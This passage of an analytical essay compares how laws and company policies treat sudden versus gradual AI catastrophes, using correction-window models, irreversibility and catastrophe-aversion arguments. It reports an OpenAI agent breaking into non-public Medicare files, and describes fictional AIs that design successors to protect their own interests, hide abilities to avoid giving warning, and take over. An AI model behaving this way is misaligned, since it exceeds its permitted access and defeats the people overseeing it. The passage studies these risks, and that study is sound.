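The last test requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, so gradual disempowerment could pass if nobody could reverse it. It would be less likely to pass the other tests. People who lost all their political influence but stayed rich and healthy wouldn't have suffered severe harm as OpenAI defines it. The danger would also be hard to measure by testing a model, because it depends so much on what employers, voters and governments do with AI. Mass unemployment could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars,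 but it wouldn't be instantaneous, and it wouldn't be irremediable if governments could compensate people or create other jobs.

OpenAI also removed manipulation from the framework in this version. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead handle this risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring for violations.

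Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" much more broadly. It uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms that AI could do, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic explicitly chose this meaning over a legal definition such as California's. But the policy's specific thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

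The threshold for sabotage is well suited to dangers that stay hidden for a long time. It applies when an AI system could plausibly do something irreversible that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does this when it designs a successor to protect its own interests, more than two years before the attack. A rule triggered only by deaths would have given the company nothing to respond to until the attack began.

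### Britain's list of slow risks

The British government keeps separate lists of sudden and slow risks. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are events severe enough to need an emergency response. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 longer-term problems that wear away the economy, communities, national security or people's way of life. The document's web page describes it as the first assessment the government has designed specifically for medium- and long-term risks.

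The 26 risks include AI and disinformation. According to the AI entry, if businesses automate cognitive work, fewer people may have jobs and the government may collect less income tax. The entry on large technology companies is the closest to gradual disempowerment. It describes a future in which a few dominant companies threaten to leave the country unless they get low taxes and less regulation, and the government loses some of its control. In that future, though, the companies gain power rather than the AI systems.

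The government found that its usual method, estimating how likely an event is and how much damage it would do, works less well for widespread, long-lasting risks. Asking how likely "job displacement" is to happen next year, for example, makes little sense. The analysis instead uses published research, workshops about possible futures and maps of how the risks affect one another. But the AI entry contains no probability or damage estimate, so a minister choosing between preparing for job losses and preparing for a flood couldn't easily compare them.

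A risk can also be on the list without anyone dealing with it. The entry's three examples of measures against AI risks are an institute that tests advanced models, an AI laboratory in the health service and a laboratory for security research. None of them would replace lost wages or tax revenue. The analysis is guidance, whereas a company that breaks California's law can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

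The table below shows which slow harms each set of rules would probably cover.

| Rules | Gradual disempowerment | Job loss | Epistemic erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | no | no | no |
| European code, as OpenAI applies it | not while people can still direct each model and shut it down | no | organised manipulation only |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | only if it also caused deaths or economic damage | only if nobody could repair the damage | no |
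| Anthropic's policy | fits the definition, but has no threshold | only if it destabilised whole economies | only in an extreme form |
| UK Government's list | partly, through the power of large companies | yes | yes |

### What followed the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

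The official response was quick once the public heard about the breach in late September. Within a couple of days, the government was considering new AI laws from 2027 that might force companies to report security breaches (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new controls on the company's agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). By November, the government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

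These were still plans rather than laws, and the breach wasn't the only reason for them. The Straits Times reports that the breach intensified scrutiny of data centres and technology companies, which suggests that some of the pressure already existed. Even so, this is a strong response to a break-in at a statistics portal, and as with Three Mile Island, the direct damage doesn't seem to explain it.

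The same breach might not have been reportable in California. Breaking into a statistics portal is unlikely to injure anyone or do $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agent had also deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe. Australian politicians were apparently reacting to what the breach revealed about AI agents, and to how OpenAI handled it. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese was angry about the delay before the company told his government. This fits Kasperson and colleagues' idea that people judge how others manage a risk as well as the harm it does. There were also delays within the Australian government, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

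The response to a slow change is much harder to trace, because there is no date to start from. Three developments in 2026 illustrate the problem. Employees' share of US income fell, but that can have many causes besides AI, and nobody was required to report it within 72 hours. Many young people used AI companions. If these users are lonelier than others, the companions may be making them lonely, or lonely people may be more likely to want one. In November, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Their argument was about the future, so regulators had no incident to investigate.

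None of these harms would count as a catastrophic risk under California or New York law. If officials did less about them than Australia did about one breach, the harms' gradual pace could be part of the reason, but so could uncertainty about what AI had caused.

### Is dread the reason?

California's list of catastrophes resembles a description of dread risk, with deadly weapons, many victims and machines that nobody controls, but lawmakers would probably write a similar list if they felt no dread and just wanted rules that a court could apply. After a cyberattack, investigators can look for computer logs of what a model did, whereas showing that AI lowered someone's wages requires an estimate of what that person would have earned without it.

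A developer's control over a harm also matters. A company can test whether its model would help someone make a virus, and refuse to release it if so, but it can't test how many employers will replace their staff. If it holds its model back, those employers may buy a rival's. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what other companies do, which is that the overall risk depends on all of them. The problem is worse for job losses, because thousands of employers decide whether to replace staff.

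Older institutions already deal with some slow economic harms, so a government that leaves job losses out of an AI safety law is not necessarily ignoring them. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has reported on the public finances since 2010, and its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025) separately covers risks from sudden shocks and from long-term trends. If AI shrinks the tax base, the office should notice without an AI law. Unemployment benefits and labour laws also existed long before AI.

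This is a weaker excuse for leaving out gradual disempowerment. Statistical offices count jobs and tax receipts, but they don't measure how much influence people have over the decisions that affect them. Epistemic erosion is an intermediate case, because schools, courts and broadcasting regulators all help people tell what is true, but none is responsible for the whole problem. In the United States, constitutional protection for free speech also makes it hard to pass laws against false information.

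Some evidence counts against the idea that lawmakers simply followed public fear. In surveys, people worry more about misinformation than about superintelligence, so a legislature following their worries would have started with misinformation. The exclusion of losses on shares is also hard to explain by a fear of sudden events. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer from a slow threat whose causes they could measure in tonnes, which suggests that being able to measure a harm can matter more than its speed.

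Lawmakers' dread could still have played a part, since surveys of the public don't show what legislators or their expert advisers feared. To find out, researchers would have to compare many sudden and slow hazards that did similar amounts of harm and had equally clear causes, and measure how long governments took to act on each. Two nearly identical state laws, a voluntary code and one data breach are far too few cases for that.

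## Do dread and suddenness track irreversibility and lost chances for correction?

Dread partly reflects whether people could correct a harm, and suddenness reflects how long they would have to correct it. Both can mislead people about whether a harm is reversible. A stock market can crash in a day and recover within a year, while people could lose control of their institutions over decades and never regain it.

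Three of the ratings in Slovic and colleagues' broad dread factor relate to correction: "hard to reduce", "uncontrollable" and "dangerous to future generations". None quite measures whether people could undo the harm. The control scale in the original studies covers only whether people can avoid harm through their own skill or diligence. Airline passengers can't do much about a faulty engine, but investigators can find the fault and airlines can fix it. "Hard to reduce" is closer to a measure of reversibility, though people can repair some harms that they can't prevent, such as storm damage to power lines. A high dread score is therefore only rough evidence that a harm is irreversible.

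Suddenness is a separate cue from dread, since ratings of delay were only weakly related to the dread factor in the 2013 data. A fast harm leaves less time to respond if other factors are equal. They often aren't, and a simple model helps show which ones matter.

### The correction window

The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can prevent or undo the outcome. People can correct a harm if:

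time to recognise it + time to respond < time to the point of no return

Timing starts when the harmful process begins. The correction window is the time between when people recognize the process and when it becomes irreversible, and they have to complete their response within that window.

Suppose an AI takeover is complete within two weeks, and governments would need three months to agree on a response and carry it out. They would fail even if everyone recognised the takeover on the first day. Now suppose that people lose influence to AI over 20 years, recognise the problem in year 15 and need eight years to reverse it. They would also fail, but because they recognised the problem too late, with only five years left.

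| Case | Point of no return | Recognition | Response takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 2 weeks | at once | 13 weeks | 11 weeks too late |
| Takeover, with a rehearsed plan | 2 weeks | at once | 1 week | 1 week to spare |
| Decline, recognised late | 20 years | year 15 | 8 years | 3 years too late |
| Decline, recognised earlier | 20 years | year 10 | 8 years | 2 years to spare |

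Earlier monitoring saves people from the decline if they recognise it before year 12, but it can't save them from the takeover, which they had recognised immediately anyway. For that, they would need to prepare a much faster response in advance, for example by rehearsing how to shut down data centres, and even this might not work against an AI that had read the plan.

The result depends heavily on which period is measured. Both takeover stories described earlier include a long build-up, and monitoring could help if it caught the AI's preparations. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower reveals the danger in October 2027 and humans probably lose their last plausible chance of control at the end of December, which leaves a correction window of two or three months. Judging the window by the speed of the final attack would give a few hours, and counting the time until the first deaths would give more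 than two years.

In that story, the committee in charge sees the evidence and keeps using the AI anyway, so failing to recognize the harm isn't the main problem. People have more time to notice a slow harm, but they can also spend that time arguing.

### How much extra weight does suddenness deserve?

If sudden catastrophes are harder to correct, people have a good reason to worry about them more. The size of that extra worry should depend on the chance of correction:

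expected loss = probability it begins × (1 − chance of correction) × loss if nobody corrects it

Suppose a sudden catastrophe and a gradual one are equally likely to begin and would do equal harm if not corrected. If people have a 10 per cent chance of correcting the sudden one and a 60 per cent chance of correcting the gradual one, the expected losses are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.4, so the sudden catastrophe deserves 2.25 times as much weight.

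That is a substantial difference, but it couldn't justify ignoring the gradual catastrophe. Someone who treated the sudden one as ten times as important on these grounds would have to think people had at least a 90 per cent chance of correcting the gradual one. If the chance of correction were 10 per cent for both, suddenness would deserve no extra weight. The gradual catastrophe would be slightly more worrying if its chance of correction were 5 per cent and the sudden one's were still 10 per cent.

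AI researchers who estimate the probability that AI *will cause* human extinction have presumably already allowed for attempts to stop it. Giving extra weight to sudden extinction because people couldn't stop it would then count the chance of correction twice.

The chance of correction also affects how likely a catastrophe is, not how bad it would be if it happened. Survey participants might reasonably think a takeover is harder to stop than a gradual loss of control. But if they are asked to assume that both have already happened and are permanent, they need some other reason to call the takeover worse.

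### What does "irreversible" mean?

The model treats the point of no return as a single moment, but real losses rarely have such a clear cutoff. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who spends the afternoon playing tennis can never spend that afternoon working. Sunstein looks for more useful meanings of irreversibility, which apply to AI in different ways.

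People ordinarily call a harm irreversible when they can't restore what they had, or could do so only slowly and at great expense. Sunstein treats irreversibility as a matter of degree and as one part of how serious a harm is. Permanence alone doesn't justify a special policy to prevent a loss. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but doesn't call for one.

Under this definition, a gradual loss of control may become harder to reverse over time without reaching an exact point of no return. For example, people might be able to recover their influence through an election in 2035 but need a revolution in 2045. They would probably disagree about whether the loss in 2045 was irreversible or just very hard to reverse.

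By irreversibility, economists usually mean sunk costs, which are money or effort that nobody can recover. A company that replaces its accounts department with AI can cancel the subscription next month, but it can't easily rehire the people who knew how the accounts worked or recover what it paid to redesign the office around the software.

Sunstein's remaining meaning of irreversibility concerns losses that money can't match. People who mourn an extinct species usually mean that it was unique and that they valued it in a different way from money, not that it was worth a very large sum. Losing self-government could be a loss of this kind. In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people might be much richer than today, and an economist who looked only at their incomes would conclude that they had gained.

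Ten years later, Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, included among irreparable losses those for which people can do something, but not enough, and those for which outsiders can never know whether it is enough. Epistemic erosion could easily produce such losses. If a country banned AI-written news after relying on it for 30 years, its citizens would still have learned what to believe from AI, and nobody could say with confidence whether they had recovered their independent judgement.

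### Paying to keep a choice open

If nobody knows where the point of no return is, it can be worth paying to stay away from it. The classic argument comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In Sunstein's account of it, a government must decide whether to keep a redwood forest or open it to logging before it knows what each choice is worth. It can keep the forest now and still allow logging later, but it can't undo logging, so it should count the loss of that choice as an extra cost of logging.

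The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, contains a worked example about a forest that farmers want to clear. If the government keeps the forest for now, the forest may turn out to contain something very valuable, such as useful genes. Keeping it permanently is worth 320 in total if it does and only 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way.

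Suppose, for illustration, that the two possibilities are equally likely and that clearing the forest immediately is worth 200:

keep it forever: 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 60 = 190

wait, then choose: 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230

Waiting is worth 230, compared with 200 for clearing the forest now and 190 for keeping it forever. An official who considered only the last two options would clear the forest. Waiting is worth 30 more than clearing now because the official can decide after learning more. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value or, more loosely, option value. The official doesn't need to be cautious to prefer waiting, since the calculation uses only averages.

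A government that adopts AI could buy the same kind of option. For example, it could keep officials who can still assess benefit claims themselves, even after AI has taken over most of the work. It would pay for more staff than it strictly needed, but it could take the decisions back if the AI turned out badly.

Option value exists only if people can learn something useful before the choice disappears. The OECD says that delaying a decision gains nothing if the delay can't reduce the uncertainty. People would have hardly any time to learn once a two-week takeover had begun, so they would have to take precautions beforehand, on weaker evidence. A 20-year decline leaves far more time, but people would waste most of it if nobody measured how much influence they still had.

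The argument also doesn't always favour caution. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and explains that either approach can lead to irreversible losses. A country that burns less coal to limit climate change may build more nuclear reactors, which carry irreversible risks too. Delaying advanced AI could also cause irreversible losses, because some people may die of diseases that it would have cured.

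Evidence on the size of option value is thin and mixed. A 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, described by the OECD, found that uncertainty justified protecting more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the cost of giving up a year's chance to learn more was over 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay. Governments therefore have no standard surcharge to add to the cost of an irreversible AI policy.

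### Do people get only one attempt?

The case for special alarm about some risks is that people usually learn safety from accidents, but couldn't do so with these risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error can't work for existential risks, because nobody would be able to learn from the error. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, made a similar argument in *The Precipice* (2020).

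This argument is about permanence, so it also applies to slow catastrophes, which Bostrom included in the same 2002 paper. Kulveit and colleagues quote his warning that a long decline could still matter for policy today, because near-term choices may decide whether humanity ends up on that path.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more specific argument about AI, in which speed matters much more. They argue that developers can safely test their methods only on AI systems too weak to take over. Those methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough, and if they fail, nobody gets to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

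People who expect AI to improve gradually reply that developers will get many attempts, because each system will be only a little stronger than the last and mistakes will show up while people can still fix them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed both sides of this dispute in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. In his interview, AI pioneer Yann LeCun argued that technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, as a filter blocks spam.

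Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, replied in effect that cybersecurity is the wrong comparison because a company can recover from being hacked, but people can't recover from extinction. He compared permanent AI safety to writing the most complex software ever made with no bugs, and keeping it bug-free for a century or more.

Yampolskiy's demand for perfection makes sense only if a single failure could be fatal. In that case even a small yearly risk becomes large. With a 1 per cent chance of a fatal failure each year, the chance of surviving a century is:

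0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

If people can recover from most failures, developers don't need to write bug-free software. Aircraft have become very safe without perfect software or engines.

Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures, but agree that extinction would be unacceptable. The same was broadly true of the other guests. Across thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts and only 11 per cent about values.

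Language models did most of this analysis. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but that check didn't cover how the models classified disagreements. Podcast guests also aren't a representative sample of experts. Still, the results count against the idea that pessimists simply feel more dread. Optimists and pessimists seem to disagree about the terms in the correction model, especially how soon the point of no return arrives.

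Gradual progress helps only if the earlier failures are visible. Suppose developers build five systems before the first dangerous one, and each has a 30 per cent chance of failing in a way that nobody could ignore. The chance of at least one clear warning is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent

With only one earlier system, the chance of a clear warning would be 30 per cent. But if the systems are good at hiding their aims and each has only a 2 per cent chance of giving a clear warning, the chance that at least one of five does so is about 10 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional AI hides its abilities to avoid giving such a warning.

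The Medicare breach in Australia is some evidence that learning by trial and error can work, because a failure that did little direct damage led both the company and the government to plan changes. But the agent wasn't trying to stay hidden for years, so the case doesn't show whether people would catch one that was.

Continuous progress doesn't guarantee a safe outcome either. Kulveit and colleagues cite AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who has argued that a sudden loss of human control is unlikely. He instead expects a slow catastrophe in which AI systems get better at achieving what people can measure rather than what people want, possibly followed by sudden breakdowns.

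### Losing the means to respond

The examples so far assume that a response takes equally long whenever it starts. This may not hold if, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, people lose leverage once governments and employers stop needing them. In the past, systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, but AI could allow such systems to survive.

People could then recognise a problem but be unable to do much about it. Kulveit and colleagues think an AI-equipped government might predict a protest and stop it before it begins. Officials who want to check an AI's decisions may need another AI to explain them.

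The correction model can include this by letting the response time grow. Suppose that reversing the 20-year decline would take two years at the start, and an extra 0.4 years for each year that passes. By year 15 it would take eight years, as in the earlier example. The latest time to begin is then:

(20 − 2) ÷ 1.4 ≈ 12.9 years

If the response always took two years, people could wait until year 18. Losing influence therefore shortens their correction window by about five years, and someone who estimated the deadline from how easy a response looks today would set it far too late.

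Oil-funded rentier states provide the best real evidence, but they also show that a rich government isn't necessarily safe from its people. Striking oil workers helped bring down the Shah of Iran in 1979. They had that power because Iran still needed people to produce its oil, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' view that the need for human labour matters more than where the money comes from.

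Laws could slow the decline by requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting what AI systems may own or taxing the income they generate. Kulveit and colleagues expect most such limits to be stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it. Countries that adopt strict limits may also fall behind others, leaving the strongest economies where people have the least influence.

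A gradual catastrophe may not give people many decades to respond. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a 2024 estimate by Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, who gave a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He thought this would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying in the following decade. This is one person's guess, but an eight-year response would barely fit into the period he describes.

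### Would people fight back?

All of this assumes that people respond fairly passively as they lose influence, which Jedlička thinks is implausible. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protests, strikes and political movements.

Workers have resisted new technology many times. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička argues that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

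In terms of the model, resistance could make people recognise the problem sooner and respond faster, and it could even begin before the harm does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a breakthrough in AI. A prediction that AI will take control could then turn out false because it led people to restrict AI in time.

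The historical cases support Jedlička's claim that people resist, but not the claim that resistance works. He says the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades, or even permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, because the societies that corrected their mistakes are the ones still around to study.

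Some people may also resist the correction. Jedlička expects workers and companies that depend on AI to defend it, possibly joined by people attached to AI companions. He cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. A government trying to take decisions back from AI might therefore face protests from the people it was trying to help.

Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues partly about timing. Strikes and protests should work best early on, while employers and governments still need people. Writers could stop film production in 2023 because studios needed their scripts, but the same strike in 2045 might go unnoticed. Unfortunately, most people also have the least reason to protest early on, because their jobs and incomes still seem secure.

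Jedlička argues more convincingly that Europe, China and the United States are likely to follow different paths because their laws and institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence. If one large country kept its people in control, others could learn from it. This would make a worldwide point of no return less likely, unless competition forced the cautious countries to follow the rest.

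### When is suddenness a good guide?

Suddenness is most informative about lost chances for correction when the harm arrives at the point of no return, without earlier warning or a prepared response. An abrupt AI takeover could meet all these conditions. If it did, people who find it especially alarming because nobody could stop it would be responding to a real feature of the risk, though they may still be wrong about how likely it is.

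Suddenness is a poor guide when people can recover. If an AI trading system crashes the stock market, regulators can suspend trading, and some exchanges can cancel clearly mistaken trades. If a cyberattack cuts off a city's electricity, engineers can usually restore it. Both events are very sudden and could do great damage, but a response that takes weeks or months can still succeed because recovery remains possible. Deaths during the blackout are the exception because they can't be reversed, and a society should worry about them however quickly the power returns.

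Slow harms can mislead in the opposite way, by making people think they have plenty of time. The harm from carbon dioxide, for example, can continue long after people start to act. Jedlička illustrates a more ordinary kind of lock-in with the width of railway tracks. The British parliament settled on a standard in 1846, and it became very hard to change as companies built more track, trains and stations around it. Institutions could come to depend on AI in much the same way, through thousands of sensible purchases.

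Diffuse economic harm is probably the easiest of the gradual AI harms to correct, at least while voters still have power. A government that should have raised benefits in year 5 can still raise them in year 15, although it can't give people back the careers they lost. Epistemic erosion is more dangerous than its slow pace suggests, because people who can't agree on what is happening will be slower to recognize every other problem.

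Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and how complicated laws have become. These measures could help people recognise a decline sooner. But Kulveit and colleagues list where any tipping point lies as an open research question, so nobody yet knows which readings should cause alarm.

Not knowing when the point of no return will come is a reason to act early. Suppose it is equally likely to come at any time between year 10 and year 20, and a response takes eight years. A response started in year 2 finishes just in time. One started in year 5 finishes in year 13 and has a 30 per cent chance of being too late, and one started in year 10 has an 80 per cent chance. Each year of delay adds ten percentage points to the risk, even if nothing visible happens that year.

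## Is it reasonable to fear one large disaster more than the same harm spread out?

It is reasonable to fear one large disaster more than many small ones if it also destroys things that survivors need, such as hospitals and courts. The case is much weaker if the only difference is that people die together. In most experiments, people don't give large accidents priority over small ones. Extinction needs separate treatment because it would also prevent all future generations.

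### Counting deaths that come together

Catastrophe aversion means counting a loss in one event as worse than the same total loss spread over many events. A simple way to express it is to raise the number of deaths in each event to a power slightly above 1, such as 1.2, and then add up the events:

one event that kills 1,000 people: 1,000¹·² ≈ 3,981

1,000 events that kill one person each: 1,000 × 1¹·² = 1,000

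Each death in the large event counts almost four times as much as a death on its own. Every death would count the same if the exponent were 1. With an exponent below 1, each death counts for less when many people die in the same event, which economists call catastrophe acceptance.

The next table shows how much each death counts as an event gets larger, compared with a death in an event that kills one person. The economist Christoph Rheinberger estimated the exponent of 0.84 from people's choices about road accidents.

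| Deaths in one event | Exponent 0.84 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 1 | 3.98 |
| 1 million | 0.11 | 1 | 15.8 |
| 8 billion | 0.03 | 1 | 96 |

Even an exponent of 1.2 would make each death in a human extinction count about 96 times as much as a death in a car crash.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define the idea more generally. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, they call the one with more spread-out possible death tolls more catastrophic. For example, a hazard that kills exactly one person every year and a hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people both kill one person a year on average, but the second is more catastrophic. If death tolls are raised to the power of 1.2 before averaging, the second hazard counts as 3.98 deaths a year.

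Their definition allows the deaths to be spread over time and place. A famine that will either kill everyone in a region over ten years or kill nobody is as catastrophic, in this sense, as a bomb with the same odds and death toll. Catastrophe aversion is therefore no reason to fear a fast disaster more than a slow one. If we apply the idea to political influence instead of lives, gradual disempowerment is a very catastrophic risk, because either nearly everyone loses influence or almost nobody does.

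### Families, presidents and hospitals

The economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Nobody knows which. If each person takes a different plane, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that everyone lives and a one in four chance that everyone dies. Schelling thought they should fly together, since each person's chance of survival is the same and they would almost certainly avoid bereavement. But an exponent of 1.2 favours splitting up:

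separate planes: 1¹·² = 1

same plane: 0.25 × 4¹·² ≈ 1.32

The American president and vice-president avoid flying together because each can replace the other, and the country would struggle if it lost both at once. This concern is different from catastrophe aversion, though it looks similar.

The two cases show that to settle the matter we have to know what the survivors lose, as well as how many people die together. If a cyberattack shuts down one hospital a month for a year, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital each time. If attackers shut down all 12 on the same day, the ambulances have nowhere to take patients. In a more extreme example from Rheinberger and Treich, courts probably couldn't make anyone pay compensation after a large asteroid strike. A disaster can also wipe out a whole community, including its language or customs, whereas the same number of deaths spread across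 a continent would leave every community in place.

Sunstein, whose work on irreversibility came up earlier, uses this kind of reasoning for very large disasters. Rheinberger and Treich describe his comparison of three environmental problems:

- a one in a million chance that 200 million people die
- a 50 per cent chance that 400 people die
- the certainty that 200 people die

Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population, with the certain loss of 200 people. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case, but he would deal with the first problem first, because he thinks losing 200 million people would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. This is plausible, since a country that lost so many people might stop functioning.

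The main argument against catastrophe aversion is that each death matters equally to the person who dies. A woman who dies alone in a car loses as much as a woman who dies in a plane with 300 others. A government that applied an exponent of 1.2 to death tolls would also prevent one accident that kills 1,000 people rather than 3,900 separate deaths, and 2,900 more people would die.

Standard cost-benefit analysis gives no extra weight to large accidents. It multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum, which was about $8 million per death at the US Environmental Protection Agency when Rheinberger and Treich were writing. Some European regulators do give large accidents extra weight, by limiting how often accidents of each size may happen. Letting accidents with ten times as many deaths happen one-tenth as often would give them no extra weight, but some regulators require them to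 be rarer than that. Rheinberger and Treich object that these limits have little theoretical basis, which is a serious problem if the limits lead to more deaths overall.

### A conflict with fairness

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with sharing risk fairly. In *Equity and Public Risk*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1980) proved that anyone who prefers to balance risks equally between people must also accept a greater chance of many deaths.

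Two people are enough to see why. In the unfair arrangement, one of them will certainly die and the other is perfectly safe. In the fair arrangement, each has an independent 50 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both, but the possible outcomes differ:

| Arrangement | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Loss with exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
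| Fair | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.07 |

Someone who is averse to catastrophe should choose the unfair arrangement and doom one person, because the fair one might kill both.

The conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe depends on assuming that the two people's risks are independent. If they toss a coin to decide which of them dies, each has a 50 per cent chance of dying and they can't both die, so the arrangement is fair and avoids catastrophe. Real hazards rarely work this way. In an AI takeover, people would instead tend to survive or die together.

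Researchers soon tested which goal people care about more. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group and an independent risk of death for everyone in it. In a group of 100, if each person has a 1 in 100 risk, there is about a 26 per cent chance that two or more die. Of the 118 participants, 100 preferred the certain death of one person. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the test, 42 of their 53 participants preferred the shared risk.

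Fairness after the event is different from fairness beforehand. If everyone dies or nobody does, nobody ends up better off than anyone else. Extinction would therefore be perfectly equal, which is a good reason not to judge disasters by equality alone. But diffuse economic harm gives people who care about fairness a reason to worry that a takeover doesn't, because some workers lose their careers while others get cheaper services and higher profits.

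### What do people choose?

American nuclear regulators wrote in 1975 that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Most experimental results suggest the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people made hypothetical choices about other people's lives. Thirteen showed catastrophe acceptance, three showed catastrophe aversion and three were mixed.

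In a survey about the London Underground, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25–30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20 per cent agreed, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. When it came to spending a safety budget, 23 per cent wanted to prevent large accidents instead of small ones.

Some of the other evidence is less convincing. In one of Keller and Sarin's problems, 100 islanders risk catching a fatal disease and there isn't enough serum to protect them fully. Participants could share it equally, leaving each islander with a 10 per cent risk, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5 per cent risk and the southerners with 15 per cent. All but one of the 53 participants shared it equally. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, but the options barely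 differ in how catastrophic they are. The expected number of deaths is ten either way, and the standard deviation is 3.00 if the serum is shared equally and 2.96 if it all goes to the northerners. Participants almost certainly chose equal shares because they seemed fairer.

Wording can also reverse the result. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an outbreak will kill 600 people unless officials act. One programme would certainly leave 400 dead, while the other has a one in three chance that nobody dies and a two in three chance that all 600 do. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78 per cent of people chose the gamble, but when the same outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When James Druckman later mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43 per cent chose the certain option. If wording changes people's choices this easily, they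 probably don't have a settled view about clustered deaths.

The type of hazard also seems to matter. Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion when people chose between policies on power generation that included nuclear accidents, whereas Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. People dread nuclear power but not driving, so an apparently general aversion to large death tolls may be an aversion to particular technologies. People could respond to AI as they do to nuclear power or as they do to driving.

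Participants in Rheinberger's study also explained their choices by saying that officials should be held responsible for repeated small accidents, whereas they saw rare large ones as random. This reasoning makes sense if repeated accidents show that someone has ignored a fixable problem. It makes much less sense for an AI takeover, which developers could cause by ignoring warnings.

Most of these problems involved fewer than 1,000 people, and all the choices were hypothetical. People's answers are good evidence that they don't always want to prevent the largest accident, but we can learn little from them about how people would compare one disaster that killed a billion people with a billion separate deaths.

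### Are public fears values or mistakes?

Suppose a voter wants her government to spend ten times as much on preventing an abrupt AI takeover as on protecting people from diffuse economic harm. An expert who disagrees might call her irrational. Whether that's fair depends on what her fear is based on, and scholars of risk have argued about this for decades.

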